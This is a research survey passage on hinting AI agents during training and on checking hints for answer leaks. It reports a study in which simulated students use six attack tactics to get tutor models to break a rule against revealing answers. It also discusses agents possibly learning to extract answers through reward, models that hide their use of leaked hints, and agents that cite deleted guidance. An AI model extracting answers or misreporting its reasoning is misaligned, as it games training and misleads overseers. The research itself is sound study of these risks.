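The builder can also limit what a teacher can write. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a teacher sees the correct answer and the agent's past attempts, then fills in a form, choosing most entries from fixed lists. A small advisor model learns to fill in the same form from the task description alone. In a simulated shop, the form includes the options the customer asked for, such as green and size XX-large. With this advice in its prompt from the start, a shopping agent succeeded on 23.2% of 500 new tasks, compared with 3.8% without it. A form cannot stop every leak, because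 a field for the invoice number would still contain "37". But the advisor never sees the answer, so it can pass on only what it has learned or can read in the task.

### A separate diagnosis, and a judge for each hint

Yue, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, divide the teacher's work between four roles, all played by Qwen3-32B. Their tasks are mathematics and programming problems without tools, and the system steps in when all four of a student's attempts at a problem fail:

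1. A diagnosing model reads the problem, the correct answer and the failed attempts, and writes a few keywords that name the misconception.
2. A hint writer receives the keywords and the attempts, but not the answer, and writes one hint.
3. A judge rejects the hint if it is vague, misses the diagnosed error, or reveals the answer, a formula or detailed steps.
4. A repairer rewrites rejected hints. If the hint keeps failing, a fixed, safe one replaces it.

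The student starts again with the accepted hint placed before the problem, rather than getting the hint in the middle of an attempt. The same four roles could work between an agent's turns, though the extra model calls would slow the agent down.

The answer can reach the hint only through the keywords, which makes an accidental leak less likely. However, the judge doesn't receive the answer either, so it has to detect leaks without comparing the hint with the answer.

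In the worked examples, the judge corrects hints in both directions. In a geometry problem, the student had the wrong length for one side of a triangle. The first hint gave the correct expression for that length, and the judge rejected it as too close to a solution step. The accepted hint told the student to draw the triangle and work out the length.

In another problem, the student had to count the pairs of whole numbers that lie on either of two lines. All four attempts counted the point (0, 0) twice and so gave 118. The first hint was a question about whether any pair lay on both lines. The judge rejected it as too generic and accepted a version that named the point (0, 0). All four new attempts gave the correct answer, 117. The accepted hint gave away most of the step the student had been getting wrong, since the student only had to confirm that the point was on both lines and subtract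 one.

MENTOR nevertheless improved the students' average scores on mathematics tests. The table compares it with plain GRPO and with Scaf-GRPO, the best competing method, which selects hints from a library prepared in advance:

| Student | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.6% | 47.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.3% | 28.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.7% | 51.0% | 56.1% |
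| Qwen3-4B | 82.8% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

On programming tests, four students scored about 4 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

Yue and colleagues then removed parts of the system and trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics again. Without the diagnosis, its score fell from 87.7% to 83.2%. When the keywords alone were used as the hint, it fell to 83.0%. Both scores are barely above the 82.8% of plain GRPO, so nearly all the benefit depended on both a diagnosis and a properly written hint. Without the judge and the repairs, the score was 85.4%.

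The diagnosing model is the only one whose prompt includes the correct answer, so removing it may have hurt performance because the system lost the diagnosis, the answer or both. The judge rejects vague hints as well as leaking ones, so the judge's 2.3-point contribution doesn't show how much preventing leaks helps.

### Hints in grades

A teacher can start with a weak hint and give a stronger one only if the agent still fails. Liao and colleagues number their hints for mathematics problems by strength. Level 0 is no hint, and each higher level reveals more of the reference solution. Their method gives a hint only when all the attempts in a group get the same reward.

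In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested graded hints on an agent with tools. Their benchmark, Trainee-Bench, simulates an office in which the agent is a new intern who has to read files, message colleagues and meet deadlines. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes. On a subset of hard tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 alone and 0.83 with clues from people. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04.

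They describe two of the tasks in detail. In the first, the agent had to choose advertising channels within a budget:

| Clue | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct population data, which the agent should have read off a map | 0.62 |
| The right method: treat it as a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit) | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

In the second, the agent had to plan a team event. Without hints it scored 0.17, mainly because it chose an invalid date. When given the valid dates and the necessary files, it scored 0.72. Further clues about which data to use, and then about the whole strategy, didn't raise the score, because the agent still got the calculations wrong. A stronger hint doesn't help if it addresses something the agent can already do.

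The population data and the valid dates are results that the agent was supposed to find, though the method clue leaves all the calculation to the agent. The rise from 0.24 to 0.83 therefore reflects both better guidance and an easier task. The evidence is also narrow. The unaided score of 0.24 is exactly the average of the two unaided scores above, so the subset may contain little beyond what those two scores cover. Fu and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o did better afterwards without clues.

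### Five hints for the invoice agent

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) gives a third set of rules, for a model that learns to tutor. A judge rejects a lesson if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the complete solution path. It rejects these even when the tutor phrases them as questions. The judge accepts a hint that narrows the possibilities, and one that names a method after the student has made an attempt.

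The table applies the three rule sets to the invoice agent after turn 3, in which it left the delivery charge out of its sum for invoice 52. The second column gives the agent's chance of guessing correctly after reading the hint. A judge model might decide some borderline cases differently.

| Hint | Lucky guess | Wang and colleagues, for tool use | Yue and colleagues | *The Assistance Dilemma* |
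|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Check your work." | 1 in 64 | Breaks: points to no particular idea or step | Breaks: vague | Passes |
| 2. "An invoice total includes every line, not just the goods." | 1 in 64 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. "You left out the $95 delivery charge on invoice 52." | 1 in 63 | Breaks: refers to the agent's work and gives specifics | Breaks: makes the correction itself | Passes, because the agent has already tried |
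| 4. "The wrong total is on one of invoices 33 to 40." | 1 in 8 | Breaks: gives specifics | Breaks: reveals part of the answer | Passes, because it only narrows the field |
| 5. "Look at invoice 37." | Certain | Breaks: gives specifics | Breaks: reveals the answer | Breaks: states the answer |

Only the second hint passes all three, and even that is uncertain, because the judge that required the point (0, 0) to be named might also require the delivery charge to be named. Rewording the hint as "Does your sum include every line of the invoice?" would keep the same point but break one of Wang and colleagues' rules, because it refers to the agent's sum.

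The third hint breaks more rules than the fourth but reveals much less of the answer. It corrects one mistake and rules out one invoice, and the agent still has to find the faulty one among the other 63. The fourth makes a random guess eight times as likely to be right. A tutor can safely narrow down the possible answers to an algebra problem if the student still has to derive the result, but in a search among 64 invoices, narrowing them down gives away part of the answer.

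The hints also differ in what the teacher has to know. A teacher that sees only the attempt can write the first three, because the delivery charge is in the record. It can write the last two only if it finds the faulty invoice itself, which a strong model with the same search tool and calculator could do.

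## Checking whether a hint gives the answer away

A teacher model may reveal the answer even when told not to, so a careful developer checks each hint before the agent reads it. For tutoring software, *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts three things as leaks unless the tutor has permission: disclosing the answer, disclosing the decisive calculation, and narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step. A teacher can also leak the answer by confirming or rejecting the agent's guesses, or by revealing it a little at a time.

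### Counting bits

In the invoice task, suppose exactly one of the 64 invoices has the wrong total, and each is equally likely to be that one before the agent opens any. Identifying it takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. A hint that leaves $k$ candidates gives away $\log_2(64/k)$ bits.

| Route | Example | Candidates left | Bits given away |
|---|---|---|---|
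| Stating the answer | "Look at invoice 37." | 1 | 6 |
| Narrowing the candidates | "It is one of invoices 33 to 40." | 8 | 3 |
| Confirming a guess | "Yes, 37 is right." | 1 | 6 |
| Rejecting a guess | "It isn't 52." | 63 | 0.02 |
| Naming the decisive step | "Add up every line of each invoice, including delivery, and compare the sum with the printed total." | 64 | 0 |

With 64 possible invoices, one rejected guess reveals almost nothing, but 32 rejected guesses rule out half of them, and 63 leave only the correct one, invoice 37. An agent with unlimited submissions can therefore find the answer by trying every number. If it is limited to three submissions, guessing works less than 5% of the time.

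Small disclosures also add up over several hints, and a check applied to one hint at a time might pass them all. Suppose the teacher mentions that the number is above 32, later that it is odd, and then that it is below 48. Each remark reveals one bit, and together they leave eight candidates, as many as "33 to 40" does. Three more remarks, that the number is below 41, above 36, and not a multiple of three, leave only 37.

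Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, tested a defence for tutoring software, where a student can extract an answer by spreading questions over several sessions or by asking for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. The system keeps a ledger of everything the tutor has disclosed to that student. Before releasing a reply, it works out which steps of the solution the student could derive after reading it. It withholds the reply if those steps reach the final answer or exceed a set budget. In tests with two small tutor models and 60 problems, the defence cut leakage through problems with changed numbers from 58% to 8% for one tutor and from 100% to 18% for the other. Honest learners still completed 98% of the problems.

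A running count of the information revealed could cover all the hints an agent gets in one attempt. With a limit of two bits, the teacher could say that the invoice number is above 32 and that it is odd, but could not add that it is below 48.

### Hints that hand over the method

The last hint in the table gives away no bits, because a reader who has to guess right after seeing it is still right only 1 time in 64. But an agent with a search tool and a calculator could follow the hint step by step and would nearly always find invoice 37, doing the addition without having to decide what to add. If training is meant to teach the agent to think of checking every line, this hint gives that idea away.

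The measure misses this because it includes only what the reader doesn't know about the files, not what the reader has yet to work out. The problem is worse in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question. A perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about the answer before seeing a hint, so by this measure no hint could leak anything. In programming, the method and the answer can be almost the same, because a precise enough description of a fix can be turned directly into code.

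A builder therefore has to judge separately how much of the work a hint leaves for the agent. The ledger of Muttineni and colleagues helps with this, because it records the structure of a solution as well as its values. Another way to tell the two kinds of leak apart is to move the wrong total to a different invoice and reuse the hint. "Look at invoice 37" would mislead the agent, but the advice to add up every line would still work.

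### What teachers reveal when nobody forbids it

On the 30 brain teasers from INT-Bench that both models and people taught, Teo and colleagues classified the teachers' messages by how much of the solution they revealed:

| What the message revealed | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| A near-solution, or a strong narrowing of the possibilities | 45.1% | 29.7% |
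| The key mechanism | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| The answer without a full explanation | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Less than any of these, such as a small correction | 4.5% | 32.4% |

In one teaser, BEETROOT turns into YOURSELF a letter at a time, and the student has to work out the advice this represents, "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 stepped in almost at once to explain that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. One participant let the student work through the whole list, then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

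The teachers' prompt included the solution and an instruction to teach, but no instruction against revealing the solution. The figures therefore describe what these models do by default, and explicitly forbidding them to reveal the solution might lower the figures. GPT-5.2, one of the four teachers, also devised the categories and assigned the labels. The participants wrote only 111 messages, so their 5.4% represents six messages.

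Letting the models read the whole attempt before choosing where to step in did not make them reveal much less. They gave the full solution in 10.2% of their messages and a near-solution in 51.2%, compared with 6.7% and 14.3% for people.

Teo and colleagues also tested how much work the messages left for the student. After reading the message, the student either continued reasoning or had to answer immediately. On code debugging, the net gain in accuracy over the interrupted episodes was 0.17 with further reasoning and 0.24 without it. On the brain teasers, the gains were 0.30 and 0.27, respectively. Further reasoning clearly helped only in mathematics.

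For the code problems, Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages revealed the solution or made it easy to infer, so the student could copy it. Another possible explanation is that the student, a small model, abandons correct fixes when it continues working. Making the student answer immediately, without any message, would help distinguish between these explanations.

A leaked answer should help only with the problem it solves. When the student's context contained an earlier episode that included the teacher's messages, its accuracy on 100 related problems of each kind fell by 2 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in code, and rose by 4 on the brain teasers, compared with having no context. None of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier episode without a teacher produced nearly the same changes (−1, −3 and +3 points), so the teacher's messages added almost nothing that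 carried over to related problems. This is what we would expect if the messages leaked answers, but it is weak evidence of leaking because the student learned nothing from its own earlier attempts either.

### Students who try to extract the answer

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutor models a strict order and then put them under pressure. The tutor's prompt contained the answer to a school mathematics problem and an instruction never to reveal it. A simulated student then tried to get it over many turns, without any tools. There were 240 problems and six kinds of attack. With attack messages that the researchers wrote by hand, six small and medium-sized tutors leaked the answer this often on average:

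| Attack | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|
| Inventing a context in which revealing the answer seems necessary | 74% |
| Appealing to trust and rapport | 67% |
| Rewording the request so that it sounds reasonable | 66% |
| Giving a wrong answer on purpose, to draw a correction | 64% |
| Demanding the answer | 50% |
| Expressing distress or urgency | 47% |

Training tutor models for teaching did not stop them from leaking answers. Of the six tutors, the three with this training leaked answers in 64% to 75% of conversations, compared with 40% to 75% for the three general-purpose models.

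In one of their sample conversations, a student's wrong answer leads the tutor to reveal the right one. The problem requires dividing 3,000 by 50. The student insists that the answer is 22, and the tutor tells it to check the division, adding that 50 times 60 is 3,000. The tutor presents this as a correction, but it gives away the answer, 60.

When the researchers merely prompted a model to play the attacker, it did badly. It often cooperated with the tutor or stated the answer itself (its prompt contained the answer, with orders not to mention it). They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of attacks. They also tested two defences. In one, the tutor writes out its reasons before each reply, including how to guide the student without revealing the answer. In the other, a judge model checks the reply and another model rewrites it if it leaks. These are the leakage rates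 against the trained attacker:

| Tutor | No defence | Reasoning first | Judge and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | not tested | not tested |

The 72-billion-parameter model leaked more than the 32-billion one, so size alone did not help. GPT-5 leaked far less, and newer models may do better still. The defences worked well except on the smallest Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues did not measure hint quality, so a tutor that became useless would also have scored well.

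These rates count only answers that the tutor stated in full. The researchers searched each reply for the digits of the answer, then had a judge model examine only the replies that contained them. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer was between 9 and 11, which did not count as a leak. By the measure used for the invoices, a hint that narrows 64 candidates to three gives away 4.4 of the 6 bits.

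Programming answers were harder to protect. Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the tutor, gave the trained attacker a complete working program in 88% of conversations, and in 41% when it reasoned first. On multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and health, reasoning first reduced leakage from 88% to 10%. In the programming conversations, the tutor typically began with guiding questions, then gave fragments of code, and finally joined them into a program that passed the tests.

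### Whether an agent could learn to do the same

Zhao and colleagues told their students to extract the answer. An agent in training has no such instruction, but it may have a similar incentive. If its reward depends only on success, anything it writes that makes the teacher reveal the answer will tend to earn a higher reward, so training will make that behaviour more common. This is an inference from how the reward works, which the tutor study did not test.

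Of the six attacks, submitting a wrong answer seems the easiest to learn by accident, because agents submit wrong answers anyway. Suppose the invoice agent answers "52" without checking anything, and the teacher replies that 52 is fine but the lamps and shelves should be checked. The agent then succeeds more often by guessing early than by adding up lines, and it could learn this habit without anything like an intention to deceive.

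An agent has less incentive to draw the answer out of the teacher if the teacher gives only one hint per attempt, or if the hint doesn't depend on what the agent has written. To check whether an agent has learned to do this, a builder could keep the teacher fixed and compare how often it leaks the answer on the same tasks early and late in training. An increase would be a warning sign.

A teacher whose training rewards the agent's success has a more direct incentive to give the answer away, because that is the surest way to make the agent succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a hint writer alongside the model that solves the problems. The hint writer sees a reference solution and receives a fixed penalty for any hint that leaks the final answer or key intermediate computations.

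### A procedure for checking hints

A builder can first search the hint for the answer, which takes the least compute, then ask a judge model whether the hint gives the answer away, and then have another model try to guess the answer from the hint without tools.

The search takes almost no compute and catches "Look at invoice 37". It misses "the invoice after 36" and wrongly flags a mention of a $37 price. A related filter looks for runs of words shared by the hint and the problem or its solution. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses one on a helper model that answers a smaller model's short questions, and notes that earlier work on contaminated benchmarks matched runs of 8 to 13 words. Matching runs of that length can catch a passage copied from a reference solution, but not a two-digit answer.

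In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025), 41 people answered science questions with hints from a language model and reported whether each hint gave the answer away. When a search flagged a leak, the participants agreed 83% of the time, but the search found only 7.5% of the leaks they reported. It missed changes of form, such as "volcanic" for "volcano", and the hint "It is the first element on the periodic table" for hydrogen.

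A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but its verdict depends on its instructions. The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which checks hints for mathematics problems, is given the correct answer and flags a hint only if it states that value or an equivalent one. It allows methods and partial set-ups, and would presumably allow "33 to 40" too. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies reasoning passed from one model to another, uses a judge for logic puzzles that can detect partial leaks because it records when each cell of the answer grid first becomes explicit.

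Judges seem reliable at deciding whether a text states the answer. In the tutor study, agreement between the judge and two people averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect, though on only 30 examples. The judge in the study by Jangra and Muresan did much worse at deciding whether a hint gave the answer away. Participants agreed with only 27% of the leaks it flagged, and it found 18% of the leaks they reported.

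Some of that disagreement comes from what the reader knows. For a question about the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, one hint mentioned the main component of bauxite. The judge counted this as leaking "aluminium", but the participant did not. The hint gives the answer to anyone who knows what bauxite is, and most language models do, so people's reports may understate how much a hint reveals to an agent.

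In the same study, participants said that 18% of the hints written in response to their wrong answers gave the answer away, compared with 15% of hints prepared in advance. The difference is small but statistically significant, which is a reason to check mid-task hints with particular care.

The guessing test measures the leak directly. Another model reads everything the agent has read so far, together with the hint, and has to name the answer without using any tools. It also guesses without the hint, because some tasks are easy to guess anyway. If $x$ is what the agent has read, $h$ the hint and $y$ the correct answer, the leak in bits is

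$$\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x, h)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

For "33 to 40", this gives 3 bits, as before.

The closest published test uses questions about pictures. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a hint before a larger model answers. They then withheld the picture, which is like withholding an agent's tools. On 1,145 questions with four options each, three models got 49% to 51% right from the question text alone, and 53% to 54% when the hint was added. The score without the hint is needed for comparison, because 54% would otherwise look like a serious leak when chance is 25%. With both the picture and the hint, the models got 84% to 91% right. The hints therefore leaked a little, but nearly all their benefit depended on looking at the picture.

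Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues also checked whether the hint writer was passing on its own answers. On questions that the hint writer got wrong when answering by itself, the larger models did not choose the same wrong option more often after reading its hints. This check would suit a teacher that has no reference answer and might push the agent towards its own mistake.

When a hint is meant for an agent, the guesser needs to see the trajectory up to that point, including earlier hints. Suppose the teacher writes, "One invoice should come to $507.00, but somebody swapped two digits." A guesser that sees only the task and the hint is still right 1 time in 64. But the agent's first search returned all 64 printed totals, so the agent can easily pick out $570.00. Seeing the earlier hints also lets the guesser detect small disclosures that add up.

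The table shows how the checks would probably treat some hints in the invoice task. The judge follows the narrow instructions from *Beyond Repeated Sampling*.

| Hint | Search for "37" | Judge | Guesser with the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look at invoice 37." | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "Look at the invoice after 36." | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "It is one of invoices 33 to 40." | Missed | Missed | Caught, as 3 bits |
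| "One invoice should come to $507.00, but somebody swapped two digits." | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "Add up every line of each invoice, including delivery, and compare the sum with the printed total." | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Only a judge with broader instructions could catch the last hint, and the builder would first have to decide whether that hint counts as a leak. The guessing test also works poorly in mathematics, where a strong guesser can solve the problem without the hint. It suits tasks whose answers are in files or web pages that the guesser cannot open.

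Reading the agent's reasoning afterwards is a poor substitute for checking the hint. In one comparison in *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models that received a leaked answer reached up to 87% accuracy but acknowledged the leak only 1% to 3% of the time. Searching for set phrases can miss even open references to a hint. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) searches models' output for twelve phrases such as "according to the hint", but in one experiment, a judge model that examined every use of the words "hint" and "reference" found nine cases that none of the phrases had matched.

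## Training on attempts that contained hints

When a hint has helped an agent finish a task, training on that attempt should teach the agent to succeed without the hint, even though the agent could see the hint when it chose its actions.

In the invoice task, the agent left the delivery charge out of its sum for invoice 52 at turn 3. Suppose the teacher then writes, "An invoice total includes every line, not just the goods." The agent writes, "The hint says to include every line," adds the $95, sees that invoice 52 is fine and eventually finds invoice 37. The builder can prepare this attempt for training in three ways:

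| Option | What stands between the wrong sum and the new one |
|---|---|
| Keep the hint | The teacher's hint, then "The hint says to include every line." |
| Delete the hint | "The hint says to include every line." |
| Rewrite the guidance as the agent's own step | "The invoice also lists delivery, so I'll add that." |

The simplest kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to reproduce a text by minimising the loss

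$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is a token that the agent wrote, $T$ is the number of such tokens and $c_t$ is the rest of the context at that point, such as the task and the tool results. The weight $w_t$ is normally 1. Setting it to 0 is called loss masking. The model still reads a masked token but does not learn to write it. Builders usually compute no loss on tool results or on messages from others, so a hint that stays in the context affects what the agent learns, but the agent does not learn to write the hint itself. GRPO involves the same choices.

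Deleting the hint makes the training context match the one the agent will have in use, but if the agent mentioned the hint, it now cites something that isn't there. Even if it didn't, its next action may have no visible reason. In this example the reason is still visible, because the delivery charge is in the record and an attentive agent could have noticed it. If the hint was "Look at invoice 37", the agent reads 64 totals and then opens number 37 for no apparent reason. Its action still contains the leaked answer, but nothing in the context supports that choice, so the agent can only learn to guess from that step.

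When a hint comes in the middle of a task, the successful attempt still includes the mistake that the hint corrected, so training on every turn would also teach the agent to leave out the delivery charge. The builder can mask turn 3, train only on the corrected step, or go back to a point before the mistake.

### Turning hints into habits

In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a tool-using agent on hints written by people. The agent used Llama-3.1-70B and called its tools by writing Python code. The researchers tested it on ToolQA, a set of questions about databases and documents, and on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets.

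In the first round, one copy of the model solved the training tasks with tool instructions and general advice in its prompt. A second copy, which usually saw no hints, learned to assign the same probabilities to each next token. If $s$ is the task and the attempt so far, $h$ the hints and $a$ the next action, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\big)$$

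where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This technique is known as context distillation.

In the next two rounds, the hints addressed mistakes in the middle of an attempt. The researchers read failed attempts and described the recurring mistakes, and a language model found the steps where each one occurred. At each of these steps, a corrective hint was added to the end of the prompt, and the agent's model wrote a new action. In one case, the agent forgot to remove duplicates when listing the institutions behind a study. Given a hint to remove them, it wrote new code that collected the names in a set. The second copy then learned to produce the corrected step without the hint.

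| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | For every kind of task | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Untrained | Only for the right kind of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| After round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

By the end of training, the agent did slightly better without hints than the untrained agent did with exactly the right ones. The two later rounds needed only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, though AI researchers wrote them. The ToolQA test questions followed the same templates as the training questions, but in a separate experiment with new templates, the trained agent scored 86.4%, compared with 74.7% for the untrained agent with all the hints.

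At Imperial College London, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, replaced the human hint writers with a model:

1. An agent attempts the training tasks, and GPT-4o reads each failure and writes one to four general hints, such as to open a container before putting something in it.
2. The agent attempts the tasks again with three relevant hints in its prompt from the start.
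3. The researchers keep the successful attempts and delete the hints.
4. The agent's model trains on what remains.

They tested the agents on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The scores are success rates, averaged over two styles of prompt:

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | Untrained, with hints | Trained on successes without hints | Trained on successes with hints, then deleted |
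|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 14B | 79.9% | 82.1% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 26.5% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 73.9% |
| WebShop, 14B | 38.5% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 43.5% |
| WebShop, 7B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 22.5% |

The last two columns show what the hints added to training. The hints helped on ALFWorld, by about 6 and 11 percentage points, but made almost no difference to success on WebShop. Each result comes from a single run. Some of the improvement on ALFWorld may come from a larger training set, because the 7B agent succeeded nearly three times as often with hints.

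Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, ruled out that explanation in a similar experiment. Their hints were skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, and the agent had them in its context from the start. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld with equal numbers of its own successful attempts. It reached 54.7% when trained on attempts made without the skill, and 82.5% when trained on attempts made with the skill, which the researchers deleted before training. So guidance can help an agent learn more from each success, as well as succeed more often.

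### Calling a stronger model after eight failures

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, give hints only when every attempt in a group fails, since GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Their agent answers questions about pictures and can write code to crop, rotate or measure them. It first makes eight attempts without help. If all eight fail, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a hint in two stages:

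1. It solves the problem itself, using code. The researchers keep the solution only if the answer is correct.
2. It picks out the crucial steps of that solution and the expected subgoal of each, and turns them into a hint without the final answer.

The first stage guards against advice that sounds sensible but does not work. The agent then makes eight more attempts with the hint placed after the question, so it gets help at the start of each attempt rather than in the middle.

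Both groups of eight enter the update, but with the hint deleted from the second. This creates a mismatch, because GRPO weights each token by how likely it is under the model being trained compared with the model that wrote it. If $x$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $\tau_{<t}$ the attempt so far, Wang, Shi and colleagues use the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, \tau_{<t})}$$

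The hint appears only in the ratio's denominator. Suppose each action in the invoice task is a single token, and the hint "Look at invoice 37" raises the chance that the agent opens that invoice from 1.6% to 95%. The ratio is then about 0.02, which on its own would nearly cancel the update for that step. If a general hint raises the chance of adding the delivery charge from 30% to 80%, the ratio is 0.375 and much more of the update remains. The ratio therefore shrinks the update most where the agent depended most on the hint. This limits the harm from a leaked answer, but it also slows the learning of useful steps that the agent would rarely take alone.

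The finished model had the highest average score on 13 benchmarks among the open models tested. On five of them, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate with tools than without them. These results also reflect earlier fine-tuning and a reward for using tools only when needed, so they are weak evidence that the hints helped.

### Restarting with a step in the agent's own voice

In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go back to an earlier turn of a failed attempt and write the guidance as the agent's next step. Their agents work on long software tasks, where an attempt can take hours and one wrong change can make it fail.

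Going back to an earlier turn requires restoring the machine as well as the conversation. If the agent installed a package at turn 20 and the builder returns it to turn 10, the package must be removed too. SPROUT therefore runs each attempt in its own virtual machine and, after every turn, saves the changes to the whole disk together with the agent's context. It does not save the machine's memory, because the agent is not allowed to leave any program running between turns. Saving only the changes makes it practical to do this at every turn.

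For training, each task gets eight attempts:

1. The agent makes two attempts from the beginning.
2. If at least one succeeds, the agent makes three new continuations from a chosen turn of each attempt, without guidance.
3. If both fail, the agent's own model, under a different prompt, reads the attempts and the verifier's feedback. It chooses turns to return to and gives each a corrective direction.
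4. The model then writes a starting turn for each continuation, consisting of brief reasoning and one or more tool calls. At this stage it sees the attempt up to the chosen turn and the corrective direction, but not the verifier's feedback.
5. A judge model filters out starting turns that mention the restart, other attempts or hidden tests. The system runs the tool calls in the restored environment, and the agent continues without further guidance.

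When both original attempts fail, a successful continuation gets an advantage of 1 and a failed one gets 0. The training record keeps the starting turn as an ordinary turn and leaves out only the review that led to it. Unlike in Beacon, the numerator and denominator of the ratio both use the context without the review, so guided steps start with a ratio of 1 and get full weight.

In the invoice task, SPROUT could return the agent to the end of turn 2, when it has just opened invoice 52. The starting turn might be "This invoice lists chairs, desks and delivery, so I'll add all three," followed by the calculation. The record would then contain neither a hint nor the wrong sum.

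Liu, Wang and colleagues considered a simpler option, a message from outside that they call a user hint. They rejected it because agents often recited such messages, quoted test names or expected values from them, or cited them to justify later actions. Deleting the message then left those remarks unexplained in the record. The researchers give no figures for how often this happened.

They trained Qwen3.8-27B with SPROUT and with plain GRPO on the same tasks. The scores are unaided success rates:

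| Benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | SPROUT | SPROUT compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% | +9.8 points |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% | +7.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% | +24.7 points |

SPROUT also cut the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. But plain GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so comparing SPROUT with GRPO makes SPROUT look more effective. On DeepSWE, SPROUT scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model, a difference of about four tasks.

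The researchers did not compare starting turns with user hints, so the case for starting turns over hints rests on their observations and reasoning. In a test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of the DeepSWE tasks with starting turns and 49.6% when it returned to an earlier turn without guidance. The version without guidance also ran fewer continuations, 183 compared with 325, so the guidance may not account for the whole gap. Returning to earlier turns and training on the continuations may also explain much of SPROUT's advantage over GRPO.

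A starting turn can also leak the answer, even if it sounds like something the agent might write and mentions no hint or hidden test. For example, "I'll check invoice 37 next" can reveal which invoice matters. A builder should check starting turns for leaks just as they check hints.

### Agents that cite deleted guidance

Liu, He and colleagues measured the problem that worried the designers of SPROUT. They collected successful attempts that Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B had made with a skill provided. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that the agents could solve by writing code. After the researchers deleted the skill, 18% to 75% of these attempts still referred to its guidance.

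Models trained on these records learned to cite guidance they did not have, and did so in 12% to 46% of test attempts. In one attempt, an agent wrote that it would create a file "as described in the guidance". The 12% to 46% range includes cases where an agent only used the name of a strategy from the skill. Explicit claims, such as "the instructions say", appeared in 3% to 35% of attempts. The agent may still succeed, but its reasoning gives readers a false account of why it acted.

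On 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, telling the agent not to mention the skill raised the share of attempts with such references from 39% to 52%, partly because agents began to cite the instruction itself. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their agents a similar instruction to apply the hints silently and never repeat, quote or paraphrase them.

Liu, He and colleagues had more success correcting the recorded attempts afterwards. A small classifier finds sentences that cite the deleted skill, based on the model's internal representation of each sentence and how much less likely the sentence becomes without the skill. They then either mask those sentences in the loss or have another model rewrite them. Masking cut the share of test attempts that cited missing guidance by 73% to 95%, with no significant change in success rate. For the smaller model, masking affected at most 1.2% of the tokens. Masking random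 sentences instead left such citations as common as before.

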